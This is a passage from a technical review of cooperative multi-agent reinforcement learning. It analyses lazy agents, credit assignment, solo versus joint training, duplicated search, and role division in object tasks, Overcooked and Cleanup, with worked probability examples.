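with derivatives $1-y$ for the first agent and $1-x$ for the second. The more capable agent has the larger derivative because its partner is weaker. If the agents could adjust $x$ and $y$ directly in small steps, the difference between them would grow exponentially, as it did in XOR. From a start of 0.3 and 0.2, the stronger agent would reach 1 when the weaker one was at about 0.61. The weaker agent's derivative would then be zero, and it would stop learning.

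In XOR, this process gave the agents useful roles, but here one agent does the work and the other has nothing left to learn from. This wouldn't hurt the team on a single subtask without a deadline, but in a three-stage tree with a time limit, a second capable agent could save the pair time it needs.

A weak agent may learn to stop trying. Suppose it sometimes carries off an object its partner needs, which cuts the partner's success rate from 90 to 80 per cent. The team then succeeds 88 per cent of the time if the weak agent tries and 90 per cent if it doesn't, so training discourages it from trying. Sunehag and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem. They illustrate it with a two-player football team whose weaker player learns not to shoot because its shots go in less often. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists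 the same problem in teams of language models.

The worked example fits the object tasks only roughly. These tasks also reward speed, so an agent can contribute by helping its partner finish sooner. The pair usually failed the third stage, so neither agent was good enough there to make the other's help unnecessary. However, an agent that has fallen behind gets a weak learning signal even when its help is needed. If it succeeds 5 per cent of the time and its partner 30 per cent, its effort adds only 0.035 to the pair's probability of success.

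This problem is harder in larger teams. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) train teams of language-model agents and reward the whole team if at least one agent succeeds. When each of $N$ agents succeeds independently with probability $p$, the team's success rate is $1-(1-p)^N$, and each agent adds $p(1-p)^{N-1}$ to that rate. With $p = 0.4$, each agent adds 0.24 in a team of two, 0.086 in a team of four and 0.0002 in a team of sixteen.

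The agents in *s³* can send messages, and they are copies of one network, so one agent's success trains them all and none can fall behind. *Avalon-M1* (2026) points out that PPO with shared weights does well in StarCraft with only a team reward, even though most researchers treat that reward as a weak signal for each agent. Training all the agents on each one's success probably helps explain this result.

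### What solo episodes change

In a solo episode, $b$ is zero, so the effort in the example adds 0.4 and the agent needs only six attempts. If half the episodes are solo and the partner succeeds in 90 per cent of the others, the average gain is 0.22, more than five times the gain in joint episodes. In the model with $x$ and $y$, the weaker agent's derivative becomes $1 - x/2$, which never falls below 0.5, so the agent keeps learning even with a perfect partner.

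More accurate credit would help much less than solo episodes. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with the result it would have had without a given agent. In the example, the agent would get credit only when it succeeded and its partner failed. With a partner that succeeds with probability 0.9, the average credit would still be 0.04, and the agent would need 96 attempts instead of 141. The signal is weak mainly because the team gains little from the agent's effort, and solo episodes address this by making that effort necessary.

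Slow learning does not always lead to a worse final policy. In a task where agents place pegs on a board, *COSAC* (2026) used per-agent credit to speed up learning, but the methods it compared ended with similar rewards. Slow learning may have had a more lasting effect in the object tasks, because Bornemann and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily to zero, so an agent that was still unskilled late in training could make only small updates.

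A designer could also reward each agent for its own work. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) tested this on a newer version of the StarCraft battles, with one network shared by all five agents. The team won 48 per cent of battles when each agent was rewarded in proportion to the damage it did, and 39 per cent with a team reward. When the agents could not observe their own unit type, they won 39 per cent with individual rewards and 24 per cent with a team reward. The experiment used only three seeds, and in the first comparison the results varied too much between seeds to show clearly which reward was better. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports a larger advantage for individual rewards. As the grid grew, its drone teams' success rate fell sharply under a shared reward but stayed higher with individual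 rewards.

Individual rewards can stop agents from helping each other. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) uses a simulated kitchen where only one of two chefs can supply ingredients. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the credit for intermediate steps. When only the chef who performed a step got the credit, the return fell to 0.4 because the supplier largely stopped providing ingredients. Object tasks pose a similar risk, since an agent that carries the red circle most of the way to its partner might earn nothing if the partner makes the final contact.

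Solo episodes avoid this because they leave the team reward in joint episodes unchanged. They require that one agent can complete every subtask alone, as it can in this environment. In the lifting task, where the heavy object needs two agents, every solo attempt would incur the penalty, so solo episodes would teach the agents not to lift.

*From Solo to Symphony* (2025) uses solo experience in a different order, first training a shared policy on recordings of single agents and then adapting it during cooperative training.

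### Other reasons why solo episodes might help

An agent can lose the ability to work alone even if it never shares a reward. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents with separate networks and individual rewards. The agents had to visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order, gaining 1 for a correct tile and losing 1.5 for a wrong one. The agents trained beside experts and also learned to predict what they would see next.

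In one run, an agent could initially do the task alone. After about 500,000 episodes, it relied on following the experts and no longer explored without them. Ndousse and colleagues then continued training from that point with 75 per cent solo episodes. The agent kept its solo skill and eventually did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

The learner never received the experts' rewards, so credit assignment between agents can't explain its decline. The object-task agents may have similarly come to depend on each other. Being tested alone was also unfamiliar to agents that had trained only in joint episodes, which could exaggerate the difference in skill. But unfamiliarity can't explain the whole result, because mixed training also improved the agents' performance as a pair.

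Solo episodes may also give each agent more practice, because it has to carry out every stage itself. In joint episodes, a faster agent may complete most subtasks before its partner has tried the decisive move, so the partner's data contain few examples of it. Solo episodes also remove the changing partner from half of the training data, which reduces non-stationarity. Bornemann and colleagues changed all of these conditions at once, so their comparison can't show how much each contributed.

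An experiment could isolate credit assignment by having all the agents act together in every episode and changing only who receives the reward. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) did this with separate networks, though it used deep Q-learning instead of PPO. In one task, four agents cut down trees, each of which requires one to four agents to be present at the same time. The agents did not learn the task well when they received the full team reward. When an agent instead kept a reward only if it had just seen a tree and enough agents to cut it, the agents eventually did as well as QMIX, which uses centralised training, although they learned more slowly.

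In a StarCraft battle with infrequent rewards, only two of five agents learned to shoot under the ordinary team reward, while the others roamed around. All five contributed when a trained model was used to determine which of them received each reward. This model used every agent's observations, so the training was no longer fully independent. Still, the networks were separate in both cases and there were no solo episodes, so giving every agent the same reward can by itself leave some agents idle. The shared reward could therefore have caused at least part of the inequality in the object tasks.

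## Sequential object tasks: searching without duplication and solving new tasks

Two capable agents can still waste time by trying the same things. Suppose the rooms contain nine different objects, and only one of the $9 \times 8/2 = 36$ possible pairs reacts. Each agent tests one pair per round, and the search ends when either finds the right one.

### What repeated trials cost

An agent that works alone and never repeats a pair is equally likely to succeed on any trial from the first to the thirty-sixth, so it needs $(1+36)/2 = 18.5$ trials on average. Two agents that each search a different 18 pairs need $(1+18)/2 = 9.5$ rounds on average.

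If the two agents ignore each other, each goes through all 36 pairs in its own random order. After $t$ rounds, one agent has missed the right pair with probability $(36-t)/36$, and both have missed it with the square of that probability. The sum of these probabilities is the average number of rounds:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{35}\left(\frac{36-t}{36}\right)^2 = \frac{37 \times 73}{6 \times 36} \approx 12.5.$$

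The table adds a few other cases.

| Searchers | Average rounds |
|---|---|
| One agent that never repeats a pair | 18.5 |
| Two agents that follow the same order | 18.5 |
| Two agents that pick any pair at random and remember nothing | 18.3 |
| Two agents that remember their own trials and ignore each other's | 12.5 |
| Two agents that pick at random among pairs neither has tried | 9.75 |
| Two agents that split the pairs perfectly | 9.5 |

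A perfect split saves nine rounds compared with one agent, while two agents that ignore each other save six. For any even number of pairs $M$, agents that ignore each other get $\tfrac{2}{3}(1 - 1/M^2)$ of the gain from a perfect split, or about two thirds. To get the rest, they need either a fixed split or a way to see what their partner has tried. Seeing the partner's attempts is almost as good as a split, because the agents then lose time only when they pick the same pair in the same round.

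Memory matters more than coordination here. The two agents take almost six more rounds when they forget their own trials, and three more when they ignore each other's. A pair that does much better than one agent may therefore just be two agents that each search well without coordinating.

Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, study searchers that follow the same procedure, never communicate and differ only in their private random numbers. They prove that when all options are equally likely, no such procedure can do better than having each searcher choose at random among the options it hasn't tried itself. The best possible average is therefore 12.5 rounds for two copies of one policy that cannot observe each other or the effects of each other's trials.

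Duplication is harder to avoid when both searchers know that some options are more likely than others. In one of Korman and Rodeh's examples, a treasure is in one of three boxes, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A lone searcher should open the most likely box first, but two independent searchers should each start there only 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise start with the second most likely.

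Separate networks can beat the 12.5-round limit because they don't have to follow the same procedure. If agent 1 works through a list of pairs from the top and agent 2 from the bottom, they need 9.5 rounds without seeing each other. Each would still need only 18.5 trials alone, so solo episodes don't discourage this arrangement, but they do discourage a strict split, in which each agent tests only its own half of the list and so fails in half of its solo searches.

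PPO agents can learn a fixed division of labour when the same choices recur. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) trained two agents in a room with landmarks, where some goals required the pair to reach two landmarks. Hamon, a co-author of both that study and the object-task study, reports further results in a thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each agent went to its preferred landmark of the two 72 per cent of the time when the agents had drawn their training goals independently, and 92 per cent when both had always pursued the same goal as each other. An agent with no preference would score 50 per cent. These agents had no memory and couldn't see which way their partner was heading, so a fixed preference was probably easier to learn than reacting to the partner.

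Agents can also learn habits that are too similar. In a study by Jha and colleagues, language-model agents search branching rooms for an exit, and every agent sees each room's doors listed in the same order. Teams without messages succeeded less often when the exit was behind the second door than behind the first, and much less often when it was behind the third. With messages, agents claimed different branches, success hardly depended on the door, and the overlap in the rooms they explored fell by nearly half. These agents share one network, but training on the same tasks could also give separate networks similar habits.

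### Choosing without communication

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown. Research on multi-player bandits studies how agents can avoid choosing the same option while each learns from its own results. In *Coordination without communication* (Bubeck and Budzinski, 2020), two players choose among three options in every round, and both suffer the maximum loss if they pick the same one. The goal is for them to settle on the two best options, one each.

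Two players can collide repeatedly if both sample the options for a while, and then player 1 takes the best and player 2 the second best. Each player ranks the options by its own noisy samples, so when the top two are equally good, the players rank them in opposite orders half the time and then choose the same option in every remaining round.

The players could agree to treat options as tied if their estimated payoffs differ by less than some threshold. In a tie, player 1 would take the lower-numbered option and player 2 the higher-numbered one. But they can still choose the same option when the true difference is close to the threshold. Player 1 may conclude that option 2 is clearly better and take it, while player 2 sees a tie and takes option 2 because it has the higher number.

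Bubeck and Budzinski remedy this by drawing the threshold at random before play starts and using the same value for both players. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and the players' estimates of the difference are within 0.01 of each other, it falls between the two estimates at most 5 per cent of the time. Their full method also divides all possible estimates into regions, arranged so that players whose estimates fall in neighbouring regions never choose the same option.

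With this method, the players avoid all collisions over $T$ rounds with probability at least $1 - 1/T$. Their regret, the amount they lose compared with players who know the best options from the start, grows only as $\sqrt{T \log T}$. *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) extends the result to any number of players and options. The players may agree on a strategy beforehand and need a public source of randomness, such as the weather, but they do not communicate once play begins.

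Players do not always need this shared randomness. Bubeck and Budzinski also give a deterministic strategy whose regret grows at the same rate, but its players sometimes collide on purpose to signal to each other. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) removes the need for shared randomness even when an adversary sets the payoffs.

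For agents with separate networks, joint training replaces the agreement before play. It can give them different rules, such as "take the lower-numbered option" and "take the higher-numbered one". They also may not need a random threshold. The theory uses one to guarantee good results on every possible problem, including one chosen to sit exactly on the boundary. The object tasks have random layouts, so a fixed boundary would seldom cause trouble.

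The guarantees are of little use for episodes of 1,000 steps. For $K$ options, the bound of Bubeck and colleagues grows as $K^{11/2}$, so increasing the options from three to nine multiplies it by about 420. Players also keep collecting rewards from a good option, whereas a search for the right pair of objects ends when one agent finds it.

Research on coordinated exploration is closer to this kind of search. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that agents exploring at the same time need to adapt to what any of them observes, stick with a plan long enough to learn from it, and pursue different plans. Its method, seed sampling, gives each agent a random seed. In *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each agent keeps its seed throughout the experiment and combines it with the data gathered by all the agents.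 The seeds make the agents behave differently from each other and keep each agent consistent over time.

Agents with separate PPO networks might get some of the same benefit from their different weights, which also stay fixed during an episode. But they have no access to their partner's data, so they can adapt only to the work they see it do. A designer could reward agents for avoiding redundant exploration, as *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) does, but that method uses the agents' joint observations and MAPPO's centralised critic.

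### New shapes and colours

Bornemann and colleagues tested the pair that had trained on a mixture of solo and joint episodes. In the first test, they replaced every loose object with one of an unfamiliar shape and colour. The pair's success rates did not fall. In videos, the agents treated the new objects like the old ones and kept trying combinations until something happened.

During training, an object's colour and shape never indicated what it did, so the agents had no associations to unlearn. The test shows that they can recognise unfamiliar things as objects and apply the same search to them, which a good solo searcher could also do.

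The result is evidence against a division of labour by colour. If agent 1 had learned to start with red objects and agent 2 with blue ones, new colours should have disrupted that split and slowed the pair down. A split by location, with one agent turning left and the other right, would still work with new colours.

### Tasks that need both agents

For the second test, Bornemann and colleagues replaced the landmark and lemon subtasks with three that no agent can complete alone:

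| Subtask | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Activate landmarks | Each agent can activate only one of two landmarks, and they must do so within ten steps of each other |
| Meeting point | Both agents must activate the same landmark within ten steps of each other |
| Lemon hunt | Only one agent can turn the right object into a lemon, and only the other can consume it |

Over 4,800 episodes, the pair performed well even though the agents had never needed to cooperate in training. This rules out one agent doing all the work while the other stays idle.

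The 2023 paper reports that the pair narrowly outperformed agents trained only on task trees with forced cooperation. Hamon revises this in the thesis, where the two do not differ significantly. Even so, direct practice surprisingly gave no advantage. Both texts suggest that the forced tasks are too hard to learn without easier ones first. Agents trained only on forced tasks may also have lacked solo practice, since they can't complete such tasks alone.

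The ten-step window seems to call for close coordination, but persistence can do much of the work. Suppose each agent visits its landmark once, starting at a random moment in a period of 300 steps, and keeps activating it for $d$ steps. The pair succeeds if the visits overlap or miss each other by at most ten steps, which has probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d+10}{300}\right)^2.$$

This is 7 per cent for a single brief activation. It rises to 36 per cent if the agents stay for 50 steps and 60 per cent if they stay for 100, even though neither takes notice of the other. Repeated visits would raise it further. The trained agents do seem persistent. Bornemann and colleagues report that when a familiar action doesn't work, the agents repeat it for some time before exploring.

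Splitting up helps with the two landmarks, because the agents have to be in different places. At the meeting point, an agent that finds the landmark has to wait there or return when its partner arrives. The lemon hunt has no ten-step window, so two agents that try everything they find should eventually complete it. The paper measures success by stage, not by type of subtask, so it is hard to tell whether the agents are equally good at all three. Good results at the meeting point would be the strongest evidence that they respond to each other.

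### The pressure plate

The third test was a new task with two roles. One agent had to stay near a pressure plate and keep activating it. The other had to carry an object to the in-out machine, which worked only while the plate was active. The pair solved 45 per cent of trials.

Videos show that both agents often activate the plate and walk away. When it switches off, both hurry back to activate it again, and they can repeat this many times. In many trials, one agent eventually stops going back, explores and brings the object to the machine. Bornemann and colleagues suggest that this happens because the agents learned to split up during training.

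Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose each agent independently has a 3 per cent chance of leaving in each round of the loop. The chance that exactly one leaves is $2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97 = 5.8$ per cent per round. Over ten rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.058)^{10} \approx 0.45.$$

These numbers are invented, and the agent that leaves would still have to find the object and deliver it. But they show that the agents could succeed 45 per cent of the time without either taking account of the other. Hamon notes that the agents seem to switch periodically between the interactions they try, though this still needs to be confirmed. An agent that did so would eventually break out of the loop whatever its partner did.

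The agent that stays behind may not be cooperating deliberately either. If it remains stuck in the loop, it keeps reactivating the plate, which is roughly what the task requires. The pair would then succeed because only one agent managed to leave the loop.

A record of which agent leaves would help explain how the symmetry breaks. If the same agent nearly always leaves, the two networks have learned different behaviors. If each leaves about half the time, the outcome depends on chance or on the situation, such as which agent is nearer to an object.

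Another useful test would replace one agent with a simple program that always holds the plate. If the remaining agent solved nearly every trial, most of the pair's failures would come from difficulty taking different roles. If it still solved only about half, the search for the object would be the main obstacle.

### Six stages without rewards

In the last test, the task trees had six stages instead of three, and the time limit rose from 1,000 to 4,000 steps. Bornemann and colleagues also set all rewards to zero. They report that the pair coped surprisingly well with the longer trees, and that withholding rewards improved its performance in the later stages.

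The longer trees contain more objects, which makes the search harder. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, not exponentially as Bornemann and colleagues describe. Going from four objects to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28, and an agent searching alone needs 14.5 trials on average instead of 3.5. However, the agents also have about 667 steps per stage instead of 333.

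Bornemann and colleagues interpret the benefit of withholding rewards as a sign that the agents have developed an intrinsic motivation to explore. A simpler explanation is that rewards would have misled the agents. Each network takes its last reward as an input, and in training nothing was left to do after the third-stage reward. An agent that had learned to stop searching at that point would give up halfway through a six-stage tree. If the reward doubled at each stage, the input would also reach 32 by the end, but the networks had never received more than 4 in training. When rewards are withheld, the input stays at zero, as it was at the start of every training episode, when the agents always had to search.

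With the rewards set to zero, an agent also gets no signal when its partner completes a subtask out of sight, so the pair's success in the later stages can't depend on that signal. The agents could still have coordinated by sight, or searched separately, each using whatever new objects it found.

### Separating the explanations

Bornemann and colleagues rely mainly on videos to infer how the agents cooperate, and acknowledge that the behaviours responsible are difficult to isolate. Their tests leave three main possibilities. The agents may be two good solo searchers in the same rooms, they may have learned fixed roles, or they may watch each other and adjust. A combination is also possible.

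The most useful comparison would be with two agents that trained only in solo episodes and then entered the same rooms together, but Bornemann and colleagues did not test such a pair. If it did as well as the mixed pair, joint training would have added little beyond individual skill.

Jha and colleagues made this kind of comparison with matched training and computing budgets. Six communicating agents found the exit about seven percentage points more often than six solo-trained agents working separately. With four agents, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Coordination can therefore add little to a search that any one agent could complete alone.

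Other controls would change what the agents can see or whom they play with. The table gives the results that each explanation would predict.

| Change | Two solo searchers | Fixed roles | Agents that watch each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make each agent invisible to the other | little change | little change | slower |
| Pair an agent with a copy of itself | little change | slower | little change |
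| Replace the partner with a recording | little change | little change | slower if the partner normally adjusts |

The first control should hide the partner but leave the objects visible, because an agent can also learn from what its partner has moved. If the pair slowed down only when the experimenters hid those changes too, the agents would be coordinating through the objects. The second control should test each agent with a copy of itself, in case one agent is more capable than the other.

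The recording should come from an episode with the same task tree and starting layout but a different partner, so that its movements don't depend on the live agent. The recording would be reliable only for short stretches, because the recorded agent might reach for an object the live agent had already taken.

The experimenters could also measure duplication directly by counting the pairs of objects that both agents test. In the example with 36 pairs, suppose each agent has tested 12 different pairs without success. The agents would have $12^2/35 \approx 4$ pairs in common if they chose independently at random, none if they split the search perfectly, and all 12 if they followed the same order.

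In real rooms, distance complicates this count because agents that start far apart will test different objects first even if they ignore each other. A fairer baseline would take two solo recordings from the same starting layout, one for each agent, and count how many pairs appear in both. If the agents repeated clearly fewer trials together than in this baseline, they would be dividing the search. Six-stage trees would be a good test because they have more possible pairs, so the agents would gain more by avoiding each other's trials.

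## Overcooked and Cleanup: when a high team score means cooperation

Each cook's contribution is easier to identify in a kitchen, where every soup goes through the same steps. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked that has become a common test of teamwork. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to a serving station. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. They can also leave items on counters for each other.

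Two of the kitchens differ in whether the cooks need each other to serve a soup. In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks stand in separate halves, but each can reach everything needed to make and serve a soup. One is better placed to load onions and the other to deliver. In Forced Coordination, one cook can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving station, so neither can serve a soup alone.

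Carroll and colleagues used the team's score over 400 steps as a proxy for coordination. This works in the Forced Coordination layout, where every delivery requires both cooks. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, however, one cook could earn a good score while its partner does nothing.

Untrained agents rarely complete a soup by chance, so Carroll and colleagues gave their PPO agents extra rewards for intermediate steps and phased these out during training. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), plain PPO can't learn Forced Coordination within a million steps without such rewards.

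### Language models with private adapters

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained teams of small language models on both kitchens and on two seven-agent games. All agents in a team run the same language model with frozen weights. Each agent also has a private adapter, a small set of extra weights trained using only that agent's own choices.

At each decision, a program lists what an agent can currently do, such as pick up an onion or put it in a particular pot. The model chooses one option from the list, and a planner works out the individual moves.

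The training method keeps PPO's clipping, with the usual range of 0.2, but has no critic. The team plays a group of episodes, six at a time in Overcooked, and episode $k$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_k$ is the team's return in that episode, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's returns. Suppose the six episodes end with 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 deliveries. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.29, so the best episode has an advantage of 1.55. Every choice that either cook made in that episode gets this same advantage. If one cook spent it waiting, training makes waiting more likely too.

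This differs from independent PPO with separate networks in several ways:

| | Separate IPPO agents | Mao and Perrault |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent trains | its own policy and critic | its own adapter |
| What the agents have in common | no weights | a frozen language model |
| Advantage | one per step, from the agent's own critic | one per episode, the same for all agents |
| Actions | usually single moves | a centrally computed menu of feasible actions |
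| Information about the partner | whatever the agent observes | in Overcooked, the prompt states the partner's position, direction and held item |

The Overcooked prompt lists both cooks' distances to each pot and notes which cook is closer. The program that builds the menu can also use information outside an agent's view. These agents therefore start with far more knowledge than separate PPO networks and get more help during play. Like those networks, each agent has private weights in which a role can develop.

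The menu is essential. When Mao and Perrault had the models choose raw moves instead, the teams never scored in any of the three games. If every episode in a group scores zero, none is better than the average, so the agents have nothing to learn from.

### One cook loads onions and the other waits

In Asymmetric Advantages, the trained pair averaged 6.80 deliveries per episode. One cook loaded onions in about 69 per cent of its choices and also handled the later steps, while the other waited in about 72 per cent of its choices. Neither used the counters. When each cook played alone, one delivered 4 soups and the other 2. Mao and Perrault conclude that one cook had learned to run the whole kitchen while its partner idled.

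Judging by the paper's own figures, the second cook seems to have done more than this. The pair delivered 2.8 more soups than the better cook did alone, and slightly more than the two solo scores combined. Part of the difference could be because the cooks weren't used to working alone, and the paper doesn't report the spread of the solo scores. But if the busy cook did everything, removing its partner should have made little difference.

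The cooks may also cooperate without putting anything on a counter. Both can reach the two pots, so one can load onions and the other can serve the soup. Carroll and colleagues designed the kitchen to favour this kind of split. A record of who filled and emptied each pot would show whether the cooks divided the work this way.

Waiting made up 72 per cent of the second cook's choices, but not necessarily 72 per cent of its time. If each wait lasted one step and its other choices averaged three steps, the cook would have spent about 46 per cent of the episode waiting.

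In Forced Coordination, the same training method produced 7.57 deliveries per episode. Each soup needs three onions and a dish from the other side, so the cooks must have passed about 30 items across the counter per episode. These deliveries are enough to show that the cooks worked together, since no cook could deliver alone in that kitchen, however it had been trained. Mao and Perrault also tested these cooks alone, and each delivered nothing, but any cook would have failed that test, so it adds little evidence.

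The scores seem fairly reliable. Over five training seeds, the same language model averaged 6.21 deliveries in Asymmetric Advantages, and three other models averaged between 6.60 and 7.31. However, Mao and Perrault checked how the agents divided the work on only one seed, so the lopsided split could be less typical than the score.

### Cleaners and eaters

In Cleanup, seven agents collect apples from an orchard beside a river. Apples stop growing when too much dirt builds up in the river. Eating an apple earns a reward, but cleaning the river earns nothing directly. A team has to do both to keep collecting apples, because they soon run out if everyone only eats.

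Mao and Perrault compared private adapters with one adapter shared by all agents. In Commons Harvest, the third game in the table, agents also collect apples but don't need to take different roles.

| Game | Private adapters | One shared adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup (apples) | 93.25 | 0.10 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages (deliveries) | 6.80 | 2.25 |
| Commons Harvest (apples) | 95.68 | 90.44 |

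With private adapters, three Cleanup agents became eaters and three became cleaners that ate nothing. The seventh hardly moved. Nobody assigned these roles, and all seven agents trained on the same team return. (The paper credits each eater with 57 to 60 apples, which adds up to far more than the team's average of 93, so these counts probably come from a different evaluation.)

The shared adapter occasionally reached about 55 apples during training, then declined. Mao and Perrault attribute this to conflicting gradients from cleaners and eaters, the same problem that Tessera and colleagues found in shared networks with an agent ID. The Cleanup prompt also includes each agent's number, so the shared adapter could in principle have learned seven different roles.

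This comparison used only one training seed. The 20 test episodes per team show how consistently a trained team plays, but not how much results vary between training runs. That variation can be large. One of the other language models, using private adapters, averaged 106 apples over five seeds with a standard deviation of 51.

Other research on Cleanup suggests that sharing weights need not cause failure. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained seven IPPO agents on its own version of the game, both with a shared network and with separate ones, and the learning curves were essentially identical. These agents trained from scratch for 300 million steps, so a shared policy may be able to learn both jobs with enough experience. An agent in the river also sees something different from one in the orchard, which may be enough for the shared policy to choose the right job for each.

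The reward made a much larger difference. Guo and colleagues' agents collected no apples when each kept its own reward, because cleaning then benefits others more than the cleaner. With a common reward, they averaged a return of 970 per episode. They did best, at 1,780, when each agent's reward gave every other agent's apples half as much weight as its own. Guo and colleagues suggest that this mixture makes cleaning worthwhile while still showing agents which of their own actions paid off. (The episodes were more than six times as long as Mao and Perrault's, so the scores aren't comparable.)

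Private adapters don't guarantee fixed roles either. When Mao and Perrault let the model write its own commands instead of choosing from a menu, agents with private adapters still collected about 60 apples per episode. All seven ate, and the agent that ate the most changed from episode to episode. Some of them must have cleaned as well, so a team can share the work without anyone specialising.

In Commons Harvest, a large change in behaviour came with only a modest rise in score. Apples grow back only if at least one is left on a patch. The untrained model stripped all six patches by about step 200, while the trained agents kept about 2.5 patches alive to the end of the 400-step episode. The score rose by 28 per cent, from 77 to 98 apples. About two agents harvested while the others waited, which helped the team by leaving apples on the patches so that more could grow. An agent's share of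 waits is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how its waiting affects the team.

### Measuring who depends on whom

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measure cooperation without using the team score. They describe each action by its effects and its preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it. Two actions are interdependent if one agent's action supplies a precondition for the other agent's later action. The first agent is the giver and the second is the receiver.

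An interdependence is constructive if it meets two conditions. The object has to end up contributing to the goal, and it must not go round in a loop. A loop occurs if the giver gets the object back in the same state, or if the receiver had already held it in that state. Here is a short invented example:

| Step | Action | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cook 1 puts onion A on the counter | |
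| 14 | Cook 2 picks up onion A | interdependence |
| 18 | Cook 2 puts onion A in the pot | |
| 25 | Cook 1 puts onion B on the counter | |
| 28 | Cook 2 picks up onion B | interdependence |
| 30 | Cook 2 puts onion B back | |
| 33 | Cook 1 picks up onion B | interdependence |

The first exchange is constructive if the soup with onion A reaches the serving station. The two exchanges of onion B are not constructive, even if cook 1 then carries the onion to the pot, because they return it to the cook that started with it.

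Biswas and colleagues applied the measure to agents from four published training methods. They tested the agents in Forced Coordination and another kitchen, Counter Circuit, where a cook can carry onions around a long counter or pass them across it. None of the agents were independent learners; each method trains an agent with a varied population of partners. In the tests below, each agent played with an identical copy of itself. The two per-soup columns assume 20 points for each delivery.

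| Method | Score, Counter Circuit | Constructive interdependencies | Per soup | Score, Forced Coordination | Constructive interdependencies | Per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.23 | 1.7 | 200 | 30.43 | 3.0 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.82 | 0.3 | 100 | 22.87 | 4.6 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.05 | 0.2 | 140 | 29.50 | 4.2 |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 16.00 | 4.0 |

In Counter Circuit, the COLE and HSP pairs had the same score, but the COLE pair had more than five times as many constructive interdependencies. The HSP pair also had 12.32 non-constructive interdependencies, so its cooks did exchange things, but most of those exchanges served no purpose.

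In Forced Coordination, the score and the measure rise together much more closely. When the agents played with people, the correlation was 0.81 there and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The strong correlation is largely a matter of arithmetic. The kitchen requires four items to cross the counter for every soup, and three of the four pairs in the table have between 4.0 and 4.6 constructive interdependencies per soup. (COLE's 3.0 is fewer than the layout seems to allow, so the measure may miss some exchanges.)

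The measure doesn't show whether cooperation is useful. Two cooks who each make soup from start to finish could double the output of one cook without any interdependence, while passing an onion across a counter may save no time. Biswas and colleagues also trained agents with an extra reward for constructive interdependencies. These agents cooperated more, but their task scores stayed about the same.

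Rewarding exchanges can also backfire if an exchange is defined too simply. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested a bonus for every hand-off, in which one agent drops an item and another soon picks it up. In some runs, the agents kept passing items back and forth without making progress. The rule against loops is meant to exclude these repeated exchanges.

### When an idle partner makes sense

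*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple two-agent example in which idling is a reasonable response to the task. Both agents earn 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces the worker's reward by 0.4. If the partner works with probability $b$, an agent that also works raises the chance of earning the 1 by $1-b$, so it does better by idling when its partner is reliable enough that $b$ is above 0.6. The pair's total is also higher with one worker (1.6) than with two (1.2).

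Qu and colleagues call the difference between the two agents' effort costs free-riding. They looked for it in a small kitchen where both agents earned 1 point when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in a pot. Each agent also paid 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. In all 30 training runs, one IPPO agent avoided moving and left the work to its partner. (The paper's pseudocode gives each agent its own policy and critic, and it mentions shared policies only for a larger warehouse task.)

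Saving effort doesn't fully explain the idling. An agent earns 11 points for adding an onion to the pot, so the trip yields a net gain if it takes fewer than 55 moves. Idling would make sense only if the second agent mostly caused collisions or took onions its partner would have delivered anyway. With Qu and colleagues' alternative training method, both agents worked and achieved a higher return, so the idle IPPO agents had missed a better arrangement.

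In that method, each agent trains with an adversary in its partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's return but pays a penalty for departing from the real partner's behaviour. An agent that relies on its partner loses a lot if the adversary stops working, so it learns to contribute. A parameter $\tau$ controls how far the adversary can depart. For two-player games with symmetric payoffs, Qu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium has a difference in effort costs above $\delta$ once

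$$\tau > \frac{C}{\delta^2},$$

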